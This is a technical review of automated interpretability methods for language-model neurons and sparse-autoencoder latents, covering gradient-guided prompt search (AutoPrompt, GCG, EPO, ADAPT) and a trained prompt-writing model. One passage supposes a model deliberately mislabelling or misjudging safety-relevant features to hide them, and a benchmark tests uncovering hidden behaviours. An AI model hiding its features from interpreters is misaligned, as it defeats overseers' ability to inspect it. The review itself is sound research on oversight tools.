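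Researchers have nevertheless kept using dataset examples and language models to label latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies OpenAI's general approach on a large scale to sparse autoencoders and makes its explanations public. *ADAPT* (2026) still calls dataset search the standard approach. It takes its latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, and their statistics and examples from Neuronpedia, an online database. The corpus search for such latents has already been done, and anyone can look up the results.

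### Optimizing the label instead of the input

When a language model labels a latent, it has to generate an explanation, which is harder than judging one. In *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025), Schulz and Fallows instead find the label by gradient descent and use the model only to judge it.

The label is a single token at a fixed place in a prompt. The prompt gives a sentence and one of its words, and asks whether the word is an example of the label's concept. The judge, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, answers 0 or 1. During the search, the label is a mixture of tokens with weights p = softmax(v), and the search adjusts the scores v to minimize

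L = L(accuracy) + λ₁ L(entropy) + λ₂ L(naturalness)

The accuracy term measures how well the judge's answers match the feature's real activations on a set of texts. The entropy term, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is zero when one token has all the weight and about 0.69 when two tokens share it equally, so it pushes the mixture towards a single token. The naturalness term penalizes tokens to which the judge assigns low probability at that place in the prompt.

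This method uses the same kind of relaxation as early attempts to optimize text, but it rewards accurate predictions instead of high activation. The activations are fixed data, and the gradient runs through the judge, not the model under study. The label also has to predict where the feature is inactive, which penalizes overly broad labels. But the search never gives the model under study a new input, so it can't separate two things that always occur together in the texts.

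Schulz and Fallows tested the method on artificial features they had defined themselves, each either on or off at each word. A feature for animals got the label "animal" after about 500 steps, and one for numbers got "number". A feature for Chinese text got the Chinese word for "Chinese", although the rest of the prompt was in English. A feature for mammals got "mamm", the beginning of a word, even though the vocabulary contains "mammals".

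Their first attempt to label the mammal feature produced "animal". They had drawn equal numbers of active and inactive words, but few of the inactive words named animals. If, say, one in 50 inactive words named a bird or a fish, the label "animal" would be wrong for only 1% of the training words. They solved the problem by adding more examples of animals that aren't mammals. The label depended on which contrasts the corpus contained, much as BERT's neurons had seemed to change meaning from one corpus to another.

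A feature for palindromes failed for a different reason. The judge could not recognize palindromes reliably even when it had the correct label, and the search settled on "a". Schulz and Fallows also adjusted the settings for individual features. They have not yet tried the method on latents from a real sparse autoencoder, which activate with varying strength.

They suggest that the method could be useful if a language model deliberately gave bad labels to features that matter for safety, since the model would no longer propose the labels. But the model would still judge them, and it could give misleading answers at that stage to hide a feature.

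## Searching over tokens for fluent prompts (2020–2024)

Relaxing the tokens let a search follow the gradient, but it produced inputs that weren't text. Another approach keeps the input a real sequence of tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to pick candidate tokens to try next.

### Shortlist, then check

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used this approach to find out what BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, had learned before anyone trained them further for a particular task. To test for sentiment, they gave the model a film review followed by a few extra words and a blank, and looked at which words it predicted for the blank. The extra words were the same for every review. The search improved one of them at a time:

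1. Compute the gradient of the right answer's log-probability with respect to the word's embedding.
2. Use it to estimate the effect of every possible replacement, and shortlist the best k.
3. Run the model on all k altered prompts and keep the best.

In the earlier example with f = xy, the gradient predicted a gain of 1 from a swap that gained nothing. Step 3 catches such overestimates, so they only waste a trial, but it can't recover a good token that never made the shortlist.

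RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly with the optimized words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", compared with 85.2% with the handwritten "this movie was". It is hard to see why the optimized words work better.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of two methods from that year that changed how the search uses the gradient. The method keeps a continuous vector for each position in the prompt. At every step it rounds the vectors to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient there and applies it to the unrounded vectors, so that small steps add up until the nearest token changes. The paper also added a fluency loss. With it, prompts optimized on one model did slightly better on four larger ones than prompts optimized without it, though the differences were smaller than the standard errors.

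Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) introduced ARCA in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. ARCA averages gradients taken at several random tokens, because a single gradient is reliable only near the token where it was taken. When ARCA changes a token in the model's output, it also computes each candidate's exact probability given the preceding tokens, which the gradient leaves out. To make prompts more natural, the researchers added a perplexity term.

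The shortlist remains a rough guide. *ADAPT* examined swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and found that those near the top of the list improved the activation barely more often than those further down, but accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The estimate also undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

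Thompson and colleagues applied gradient-guided swaps to units inside Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Part of their technique came from research on adversarial prompts, including the search method Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which they extended. Their own method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for a prompt t of n tokens that maximizes

L(t) = f(t) − λC(t)

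where f(t) is the unit's activation and C(t) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens. Here p is the probability that a language model gives a token after the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the cross-entropy would be log 50, or about 3.9, and the perplexity would be 50. Pythia-12B also supplied these probabilities, although any model with the same tokens would do, and larger ones gave more understandable prompts.

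The best λ varies from unit to unit, so EPO works with eight values at once, spaced from 0.1 to 10. It keeps one prompt for each:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of L and shortlist 512 tokens for every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one token with one from the shortlist for its position.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies to get their real activations and cross-entropies.
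5. For each λ, keep the copy with the highest L. One copy may win several of the eight places.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat 300 times. Selection for all eight values of λ uses the same 256 copies, so a prompt selected for high activation can have a descendant that is selected for fluency. Preventing a copy from being selected more than once made the results substantially worse.

The search still gets stuck easily, so every 30 rounds EPO draws a random λ and keeps only the best prompt for it. Ten rounds later, the prompts are typically better than before at every level of fluency. With poor settings, EPO doesn't produce fluent text.

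A run takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card and tests 76,800 prompts, or just under a million tokens. For one comparison, Thompson and colleagues searched 500 million tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training data. By this rough count, searching the corpus takes less computation when studying more than about 540 units.

### The frontier of one neuron

Each run produces a *Pareto frontier*, the set of prompts that no other prompt found by the search beats on both activation and fluency. This table shows part of the frontier for neuron 2 in layer 12. The cross-entropies are the logarithms of the published perplexities, and the last three columns give L for three values of λ.

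| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KESTON has not escaped entirely un | 4.61 | 4.05 | 4.21 | 2.99 | 0.56 |
| MORESTON but has not escaped entirely un | 5.11 | 4.66 | 4.64 | 3.24 | 0.45 |
| TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un | 6.00 | 6.46 | 5.35 | 3.41 | −0.46 |
| TeV. Yet our own modest on was not entirely escaped un | 6.32 | 7.17 | 5.60 | 3.45 | −0.85 |
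| WESTINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un | 6.75 | 8.69 | 5.88 | 3.27 | −1.94 |

The last prompt is best at λ = 0.1, the fourth at 0.4, and the first at 1. Twelve-token excerpts from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues regard anything below 6 as within the normal range, which includes the first two prompts.

All five prompts contain "not", "entirely" and "escaped", and end in "un", so the neuron might respond to phrases like "not entirely unscathed". But the prompts come from a single run, which produced each one from earlier prompts by swapping one token at a time, so they may share these words only because they derive from the same earlier prompt.

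Thompson and colleagues partially check for this by trying 32 replacement tokens at each position in a finished prompt and recording how far the activation falls. If it falls sharply even with the best replacement, the neuron needs that exact token. The check showed that a neuron in layer 2 depended on the last few tokens, while the one in layer 12 also used earlier context.

EPO can also maximize a model's output. For the token "grand", Thompson and colleagues maximized its logit minus the highest other logit. They rejected prompts containing the word, because otherwise the search often just repeats it. One result was "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", after which "grand" was the most likely next token, presumably as the start of "grand opening".

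### What dataset examples had missed

Thompson and colleagues studied neuron 5 in layer 10 most closely, running EPO 60 times from different random prompts. At activations above 5, the neuron responds almost only to phrases that introduce an example.

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 |
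| company-phone-number,email-address Exsample | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 |
| Created // any percentage omissions, example f.ie. | 7.43 | 8.02 |

They compared these runs with the 64 excerpts that most activated the neuron in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the optimized prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the excerpts, and less fluent prompts reached even higher activations. The search also showed that the neuron responds to the Spanish "ejemplo", to misspellings such as "exmaple", and to combinations such as "example f.ie." that would be almost impossible to find in a corpus.

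Thompson and colleagues infer from the combinations that the neuron responds to several phrases, and more strongly when more than one is present. The table only weakly supports this. "Example f.ie." scores only slightly higher than the ordinary "so for example" in the first row and much lower than the same phrase in the fifth. The surrounding words evidently matter a lot, so a test of the idea would have to keep them fixed and change only the phrase.

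Misspellings are easier to test by hand. Once dataset examples suggest that a neuron responds to "for example", a researcher who thinks to try a misspelling can type "exmaple" and check whether the neuron activates.

### Where the prompts mislead

Many prompts that have nothing to do with examples activate the same neuron up to a value of about 5. Someone looking only at the strongest prompts would miss this, as they would if they looked only at the strongest dataset examples. A single run can also miss the main pattern, since the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across the 60 runs. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO only once each on the neuron in layer 12 and five others, so those frontiers may be far from the best possible.

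The strongest prompts for another neuron, in layer 3, had no common theme. The neuron seemed to respond to words like "modules" and "subsystem", to list items such as "1:", and to "depending". EPO found higher activations than the corpus search here too, but this did little to explain the neuron. Thompson and colleagues suggested using EPO on the latents of sparse autoencoders instead, which *evolutionary prompt optimization for sae feature* did later in 2024.

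Their broadest comparison used random directions in the residual stream, 50 in each of seven layers. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO found prompts that matched the directions better than anything in 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus did slightly better, so EPO's advantage for these directions came entirely from unusual text. The model may not represent anything along random directions, though, and the result might be different for neurons, as it was for the "example" neuron.

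### Is fluency the text version of a frequency regularizer?

The fluency penalty, like a penalty on fine detail in an image, is a term in the objective meant to exclude inputs that activate a unit without making sense. The image penalty uses frequency weights, which express only that most of a photograph's energy is in broad shapes. The fluency penalty draws on much more knowledge, because it uses a language model that has learned which words go together, what people write about and how sentences continue.

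This makes fluency a learned prior, like the generators and diffusion models used for images. Since C(t) is −log p(t)/n, where p(t) is the probability of the whole prompt, maximizing L is the same as maximizing

log p(t) + (n/λ) f(t)

Zhou and colleagues' diffusion method for images weighs the prior against the activation in the same way, with β in place of n/λ.

A learned prior can add words that aren't needed to activate the unit. For neuron 3 in layer 17, one fairly fluent prompt was "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", with an activation of 3.03. Its "is the" and "hit on" may be there only to make a sentence. A far less fluent prompt, "UCLA section, The CW incarnate ABC form currently 24 USA", reached 3.54. The CW, ABC and USA are American television networks, so this prompt suggests that the neuron responds to television channels, while the first could equally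 suggest theatre or streaming.

Probable text can also be hard to read. "BURG Code and SA 2000-01:9, a" has a cross-entropy of 4.45, well within the normal range, because the Pile contains plenty of code and references. *ContextBench*, a benchmark for this kind of prompt search, found that cross-entropy agreed closely with human fluency ratings on a small sample (a correlation of 0.94). But it excludes texts with a cross-entropy below 3, since very low values often come from repeating the same word.

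Improbable text can still be informative. In one *ContextBench* task, EPO had to rewrite a sentence in a story about a healthcare plan so that the model would predict "rash" instead of "sound" as the word describing the plan. It produced a nonsensical sentence containing the words "shingles" and "fever headache", which made the medical meaning of "rash" more likely. The result is useless as a story, but it shows how to shift the model's prediction.

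The penalty can exclude the unusual prompts that made EPO interesting. If the model gives "example" a probability of 1 in 100 at some position and "exmaple" 1 in a million, the misspelling raises the cross-entropy of a 12-token prompt by log(10,000)/12, or 0.77. With λ = 1, EPO would choose the misspelling only if it raised the activation by more than 0.77. For the "example" neuron, most of the odd spellings and combinations in the published examples have cross-entropies of about 7 or 8, while the most fluent prompt contains an ordinary phrase that dataset examples would also show. This is a good reason to look at the whole frontier instead of only its fluent end.

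### What the penalty does to the search

The Fourier parameterization helps an image search find good pictures, but a fluency penalty can hinder a search that swaps one token at a time. To get from "New York" to "Los Angeles", for instance, the token search has to pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles", both of which are less fluent than either city's name. Thompson and colleagues describe the same problem for a word made of two tokens. EPO's low values of λ help because they let some of the prompts pass through these less fluent intermediate steps.

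*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports a related effect in a different task, finding a prompt that makes a model behave as it would with a given original prompt. A stronger fluency penalty gave more readable prompts that reproduced the original's effect less well. The original prompt reproduces the effect perfectly and is presumably readable, so at least part of this trade-off must come from the search failing to find that prompt. EPO's frontiers may likewise exaggerate how much fluency reduces the achievable activation.

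*ADAPT* added the penalty to GCG, which has none of its own, and tested it on sparse-autoencoder latents. Raising λ lowered the activations the search reached. Three raters judged prompts for 60 latents, and setting λ = 1 did not significantly change how interpretable they found the prompts. Even without the penalty, prompts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret, and those that activated a latent more than the best dataset example did nearly always showed the right pattern.

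Unregularized image search produces noise instead, perhaps because an image allows thousands of tiny pixel changes, while a 10-token prompt has only ten positions, each filled by a word or a piece of one. Restricting the search to real tokens may therefore already have some of the effect that frequency regularizers have on images.

But the raters had an easier job than someone studying an unknown unit. They saw an explanation of each latent and its top dataset examples before judging the prompts, so they only had to recognize a pattern they already knew. Fluency might matter more to a reader who has only the prompt.

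## Prompt optimization for sparse-autoencoder latents (2024–2026)

A latent usually responds to something more specific than a neuron does, so a prompt that activates it strongly should be easier to interpret. But a latent is also inactive on nearly all text, which makes such a prompt harder to find.

### Why an inactive latent gives no gradient

For each latent, a sparse autoencoder computes z = w·h + b, where h is the model's activation vector and w is the latent's encoder direction. With ReLU, the latent is active when z is positive. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two other rules. Top-K keeps only the K largest values, and JumpReLU keeps z only if it exceeds a learned threshold θ.

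Suppose θ is 5 and a random prompt gives z = 1. The latent's activation is 0, and it stays at 0 if any token's embedding changes slightly. The gradient and the estimated gain from every swap are therefore zero, so a gradient-based shortlist is no better than a random one. If the latent fires on only one of 50,000 tokens, 32 random swaps have a 0.064% chance of including that token. After 50 rounds, the chance is about 3%.

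Most latents are in this position at the start of a search. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the average working latent fired on fewer than one token in 40,000. Changing the text often leaves a latent's activation unchanged. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared each of its prompts for Gemma 2 2B with an altered version, only 2.5% to 7.3% of the model's 425,984 latents had a different activation.

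A search can get a gradient by maximizing the pre-activation z instead. *ContextBench* apparently does this, since it reports some negative activations, which ReLU and JumpReLU would have set to zero. But the directions of different latents overlap, so text about something else can raise z without activating the latent. *ADAPT* warns that this interference matters most at low activations.

Suppose one rare word raises z to 10, while any text about cars raises it to 3. A search that starts from a random prompt will probably find text about cars first, because many swaps lead there. Once the prompt is full of cars, every swap lowers z unless it inserts the rare word, and the gradient near "car" may not point towards that word if its embedding is far away. The search then stops at 3, below the threshold, with a prompt about the wrong subject. Starting from text related to the latent would avoid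 this, but nobody can tell which text is related to a latent they don't yet understand.

### First attempts on GPT-2 and Gemma

Between May and October 2024, researchers tried EPO on latents from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. They maximized the dot product of the activation vector and the latent's direction, which has a gradient even when the latent is inactive. Each search changed a 20-token prompt over 750 rounds and took about five minutes.

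The researchers began with an arbitrarily chosen GPT-2 latent that seemed to respond to text about legalization. Their first attempt produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more than anything in about 3 million tokens of text. On Gemma, the prompts mostly matched what the dataset examples suggested, as with latents that respond to repeated tokens or to antonyms. One latent had seemed to represent prohibitions, but its prompts were mostly about meetings, and the researchers concluded that their first interpretation was probably wrong.

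Other prompts were less useful. For a latent that responds to "quite", some of the strongest prompts only repeated the word. The fluency penalty also led many prompts to begin with fragments such as "increa" and "secon", because Gemma gives these high probabilities at the very start of a text. The researchers avoided this by putting the usual opening of a chat message before each prompt.

They also tried to activate two latents on the same token, one for legalization and one for Wonder Woman. This worked only with a very weak fluency penalty, and neither latent reached its highest known activation. Writing such a prompt by hand didn't work. In "Wonder-weed", one latent fired on "Wonder-" and the other on "weed".

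The researchers recommended EPO for studying single latents during development, and considered it too inefficient for whole dictionaries.

### A benchmark for activation and fluency

*ContextBench* tests methods on 205 latents, hand-picked for variety, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each latent, a method has to write text that activates it as strongly as possible. In 500 further tasks, a method rewrites one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different word later on. The benchmark also tests whether methods can find inputs that trigger hidden behaviours in a model, and the methods were only partially successful at this.

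The score for a latent is its highest activation at any token, divided by its highest activation in the stored dataset examples. Only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 count as fluent. The upper limit is lenient compared with the average of 3.7 for ordinary excerpts in Thompson and colleagues' study, though they used a different model and shorter texts.

To help EPO get from one fluent phrase to another, the researchers developed two variants that change many tokens at once:

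- *EPO-Assist* shows the current prompts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, every 50 rounds. GPT-4o writes new prompts, some of them paraphrases of the best ones, and EPO continues from there.
- *EPO-Inpainting* stops every 15 rounds and freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, along with a random quarter of the rest. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text, then replaces all the others.

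The comparison also includes GCG, which has no fluency penalty, and GPT-4o alone, which saw the latent's label and its top dataset examples. The results below are for fluent texts and 102 Gemma latents.

| Method | Average score | Latents on which it beat the dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 97% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 95% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69% |
| Dataset examples | 0.85 | – |
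| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 17% |

The two variants have a small advantage over plain EPO. EPO-Inpainting beat EPO on 60% of latents, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 70%. EPO-Assist beat it on 57%, with an interval that includes 50%. The average scores also need caution, because one dataset example scored 35. If scores are divided by the highest activation among the dataset examples, none of those examples should score above 1. For at least some latents, then, the example's activation and the maximum it is divided by must come from different measurements.

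Latents that respond to many different tokens gained most from optimization. For one latent, the dataset examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but optimized prompts that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another latent had a misleading label and fired mostly on the number "1". The EPO methods found this, but GPT-4o relied on the label and missed it. Both examples were hand-picked.

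On the stories, GPT-4o did better than EPO 87.5% of the time. Its task was easier than in EPO-Assist, where it was given only EPO's candidate sentences, because here it was also told which word the model was supposed to predict. EPO took the shortcut of putting this target word into the sentence in 8 of the 20 stories that the researchers inspected, compared with 2 for EPO-Assist.

### Where GCG gets stuck

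*ADAPT* developed its own search after examining how existing ones fail on latents. The noisy gradient estimate is part of the problem, and so is the starting prompt. To test the starting prompt's effect, the researchers ran GCG on 50 latents, most of them difficult, from both the best and the worst of six starting prompts in their main experiment. The best was model-generated text, and the worst was a string of random tokens. The generated text led to the higher activation in 62% of comparisons.

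Runs from the same prompt also reached different activations, with a gap between the best and worst run that was typically 20% of the top dataset example's activation. Since the experiment used only one prompt of each kind, it shows that the starting prompt matters but not that fluent text is generally a better starting point.

BEAST, a gradient-free method, avoids random starting prompts by building a prompt from left to right. It adds tokens that the model considers likely and keeps the prompts with the highest activations. If the search measures the latent at the last token and the latent responds to "foo", the search has to add another "foo" at every step. This produces a row of them, although changing the words before a single "foo" might have worked better.

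EPO also fails to keep its prompts diverse. They all compete with each other, so the population soon consists of minor variations on one prompt.

### ADAPT's hybrid search

ADAPT combines the two kinds of search:

1. Start three separate groups of prompts from single tokens. The published setting is 5,000 starting tokens.
2. Lengthen the prompts with tokens that the model considers likely, either at the end or in the middle, and keep the best 30 in each group at every step.
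3. Take the best prompts found at any length, up to 10 tokens.
4. For 25 rounds, make 32 altered copies of each prompt. In each round, a coin toss decides whether the new tokens come from the gradient shortlist or from the model's own predictions.
5. After each round, keep the two best prompts in every group. Give the remaining places to the copies that improved most, but limit how many places any group can take.

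The first two steps look for a promising region before the search relies on a gradient. Keeping the groups separate prevents an early success in one from displacing the others. There are normally ten places, or twenty before a gradient-free round, because those rounds use less memory and computation.

The fluency penalty rises during the search. In round t, its weight is

λ(t) = 3 / (1 + e^(−s(t − m)))

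where m is the round in which the weight reaches half its maximum and s sets how suddenly it rises. Early prompts can therefore pass through nonsense on the way to a high activation. At the end, ADAPT returns the prompt with the highest activation regardless of fluency.

### Results on 486 latents

The researchers tested ADAPT on 81 latents from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B, and chose the latents to vary in three properties. *Density* is the share of tokens on which a latent is active. *Locality* is the latent's highest activation in an excerpt divided by the sum of its activations in that excerpt, so activations of 0, 8, 2 and 0 give 0.8. *Diversity* is the number of different tokens at which the top examples peak, divided by the number of examples.

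They measured success by the ratio of a prompt's activation to the top dataset example's activation, and by where the prompt would rank among the top 15 examples. This table compares the methods in pairs.

| Pair | Latents on which the first method reached the higher activation |
|---|---|
| ADAPT against BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT against EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT against GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG against EPO | 63.2% |
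| GCG against BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST against EPO | 50.2% |

GCG was the best of the older methods in early layers, and BEAST was slightly ahead of it in the last ones. The two tended to fail on different latents, which supports combining them. ADAPT matched or beat the best of the others in all six layers. The paper claims that this advantage also holds across types of latent, but it breaks the results down only by layer, so the effects of density, locality and diversity remain unknown.

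The raters who had judged the effect of the fluency penalty also found ADAPT's prompts significantly more interpretable than GCG's.

The researchers did not test ADAPT with its parts removed one at a time, so it is unclear which part is responsible for its results. For a latent that fires on a single word, most of the gain might come from trying thousands of tokens at the start.

EPO lost to GCG in *ADAPT* but had beaten it on 92% of latents in *ContextBench*. The two comparisons used different scoring and search settings, so neither shows that one method is better for every purpose. *ADAPT* scored raw activation and let GCG improve six prompts independently, while EPO used part of its search on fluent prompts. *ContextBench* counted only fluent texts, gave GCG one prompt at a time, and ran EPO for 150 rounds instead of 50.

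### Testing the case against dataset search

*ADAPT* argues for optimization over searching a dataset partly because a dataset may contain too few good examples of what a latent responds to. The experiments partly test this, since a prompt with an activation ratio above 1 activates the latent more strongly than any stored example. But a higher activation can come from a purer version of the same pattern. A prompt would show that the dataset had missed something only if it revealed a different pattern, as the prompts about past celebrities did in *ContextBench*. ADAPT's raters could mark a prompt as showing the pattern in another form, such as another language, but the paper doesn't analyse those cases separately.

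Another argument for optimization is that it can separate features that always occur together in the dataset, but the experiments don't test this. One test would be to take a latent whose dataset examples are all French recipes and check whether the optimized prompts include French text on other subjects or recipes in other languages. ADAPT might do worse than GCG on this test because ADAPT takes many of its tokens from the model's own predictions. Given French words about cooking, the model will predict more of the same, which brings the correlation back.

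The claim that optimization allows flexible objectives has some direct support. The researchers optimized prompts for pairs of latents with activations a and b by maximizing

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

which strongly favours activating both. Activations of 5 and 5 score 5,120, while 9 and 1 score about 3,260, and 10 and 0 score only 10. For a latent about Marvel films and another about magnets, the prompt contained "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. The paper gives three examples of this kind and no success rate. It also found that some pairs don't work, especially when both latents respond to narrow and different sequences, as with "Wonder-weed". The researchers suggest visualizing circuits, which are groups of units that work together, but leave that to future work.

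They add that optimization, unlike methods based on correlation, finds inputs that *cause* a latent to activate. This argument seems less convincing, because a dataset excerpt also causes the latent to activate when the model processes it. Neither method shows by itself which words in the text matter.

### Training a model to write the prompts

ADAPT starts from scratch for every latent. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to write text that activates any direction it is given. They call this model a "maximally-activating example metamodel" (MAEM).

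The MAEM began as a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers add a direction v to the copy's activations at one position, and the copy writes a text x. The original model then reads the text, and the score is

s(v, x) = max cos(v, h(t))

where h(t) is its activation vector at token t. The copy first learned from 8 million pairs of directions and texts. Reinforcement learning then adjusted it to write texts with higher scores. The cosine varies even when a latent is inactive, so a text can earn a better score before the latent fires. This training also needs no gradient with respect to the tokens.

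The training does not explicitly reward fluency, but another language model assigned the texts slightly higher probability than real passages. The copy has kept much of its earlier ability to write. It therefore acts as a learned prior, as generator networks do for images, so the text again depends on both the generator and the model under study.

Qwen3.6-27B is the largest model on which any of these methods has worked. Token search had previously worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters, in Thompson and colleagues' study of neurons. For latents, *ContextBench* includes an 8-billion-parameter model but gives detailed results only for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

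De Schamphelaere and colleagues also ran EPO and GCG on the 27-billion-parameter model, with poor results. The targets were 64 activation vectors from real text, not latents. The best of eight MAEM texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the target, and the best excerpt from 10 million tokens had about 0.56. EPO reached 0.40 and GCG 0.39, although they used 280 and 82 times as much GPU time as writing 64 MAEM texts. These ratios exclude the GPU time used to train the MAEM. Both searches started from random tokens, and the comparison did not include ADAPT.

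For latents, the MAEM received the encoder direction w. It was tested on 512 latents that it had not seen in training, and for 89% of them, at least one of eight texts activated the latent. For 31%, the best text produced a higher activation than any found in 10 million tokens of corpus text. For 6.5%, none of 64 texts activated the latent. The failures were concentrated among rare latents and those that depend on position, such as an item's place in a list or table. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone may not contain enough information about the context in which such a latent fires.

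They then tested whether the texts are useful for explaining a latent. A language model wrote descriptions from either MAEM texts or corpus excerpts, and another used each description to predict which new excerpts would activate the latent. The second model identified 38% of the activating excerpts using descriptions based on MAEM texts, compared with 71% using those based on corpus excerpts. The MAEM-based descriptions led to fewer false predictions but were too narrow, probably because the MAEM tends to generate similar texts for the same latent. Choosing more varied texts did not close the gap.

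The MAEM did much better on steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A language model was given eight texts for each of 334 vectors and asked to pick the right concept out of ten. It was right 96% of the time with MAEM texts and 61% with excerpts from 10 million tokens of corpus text. Perhaps few corpus excerpts align closely with a steering vector, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its latents from patterns that occur in ordinary text.
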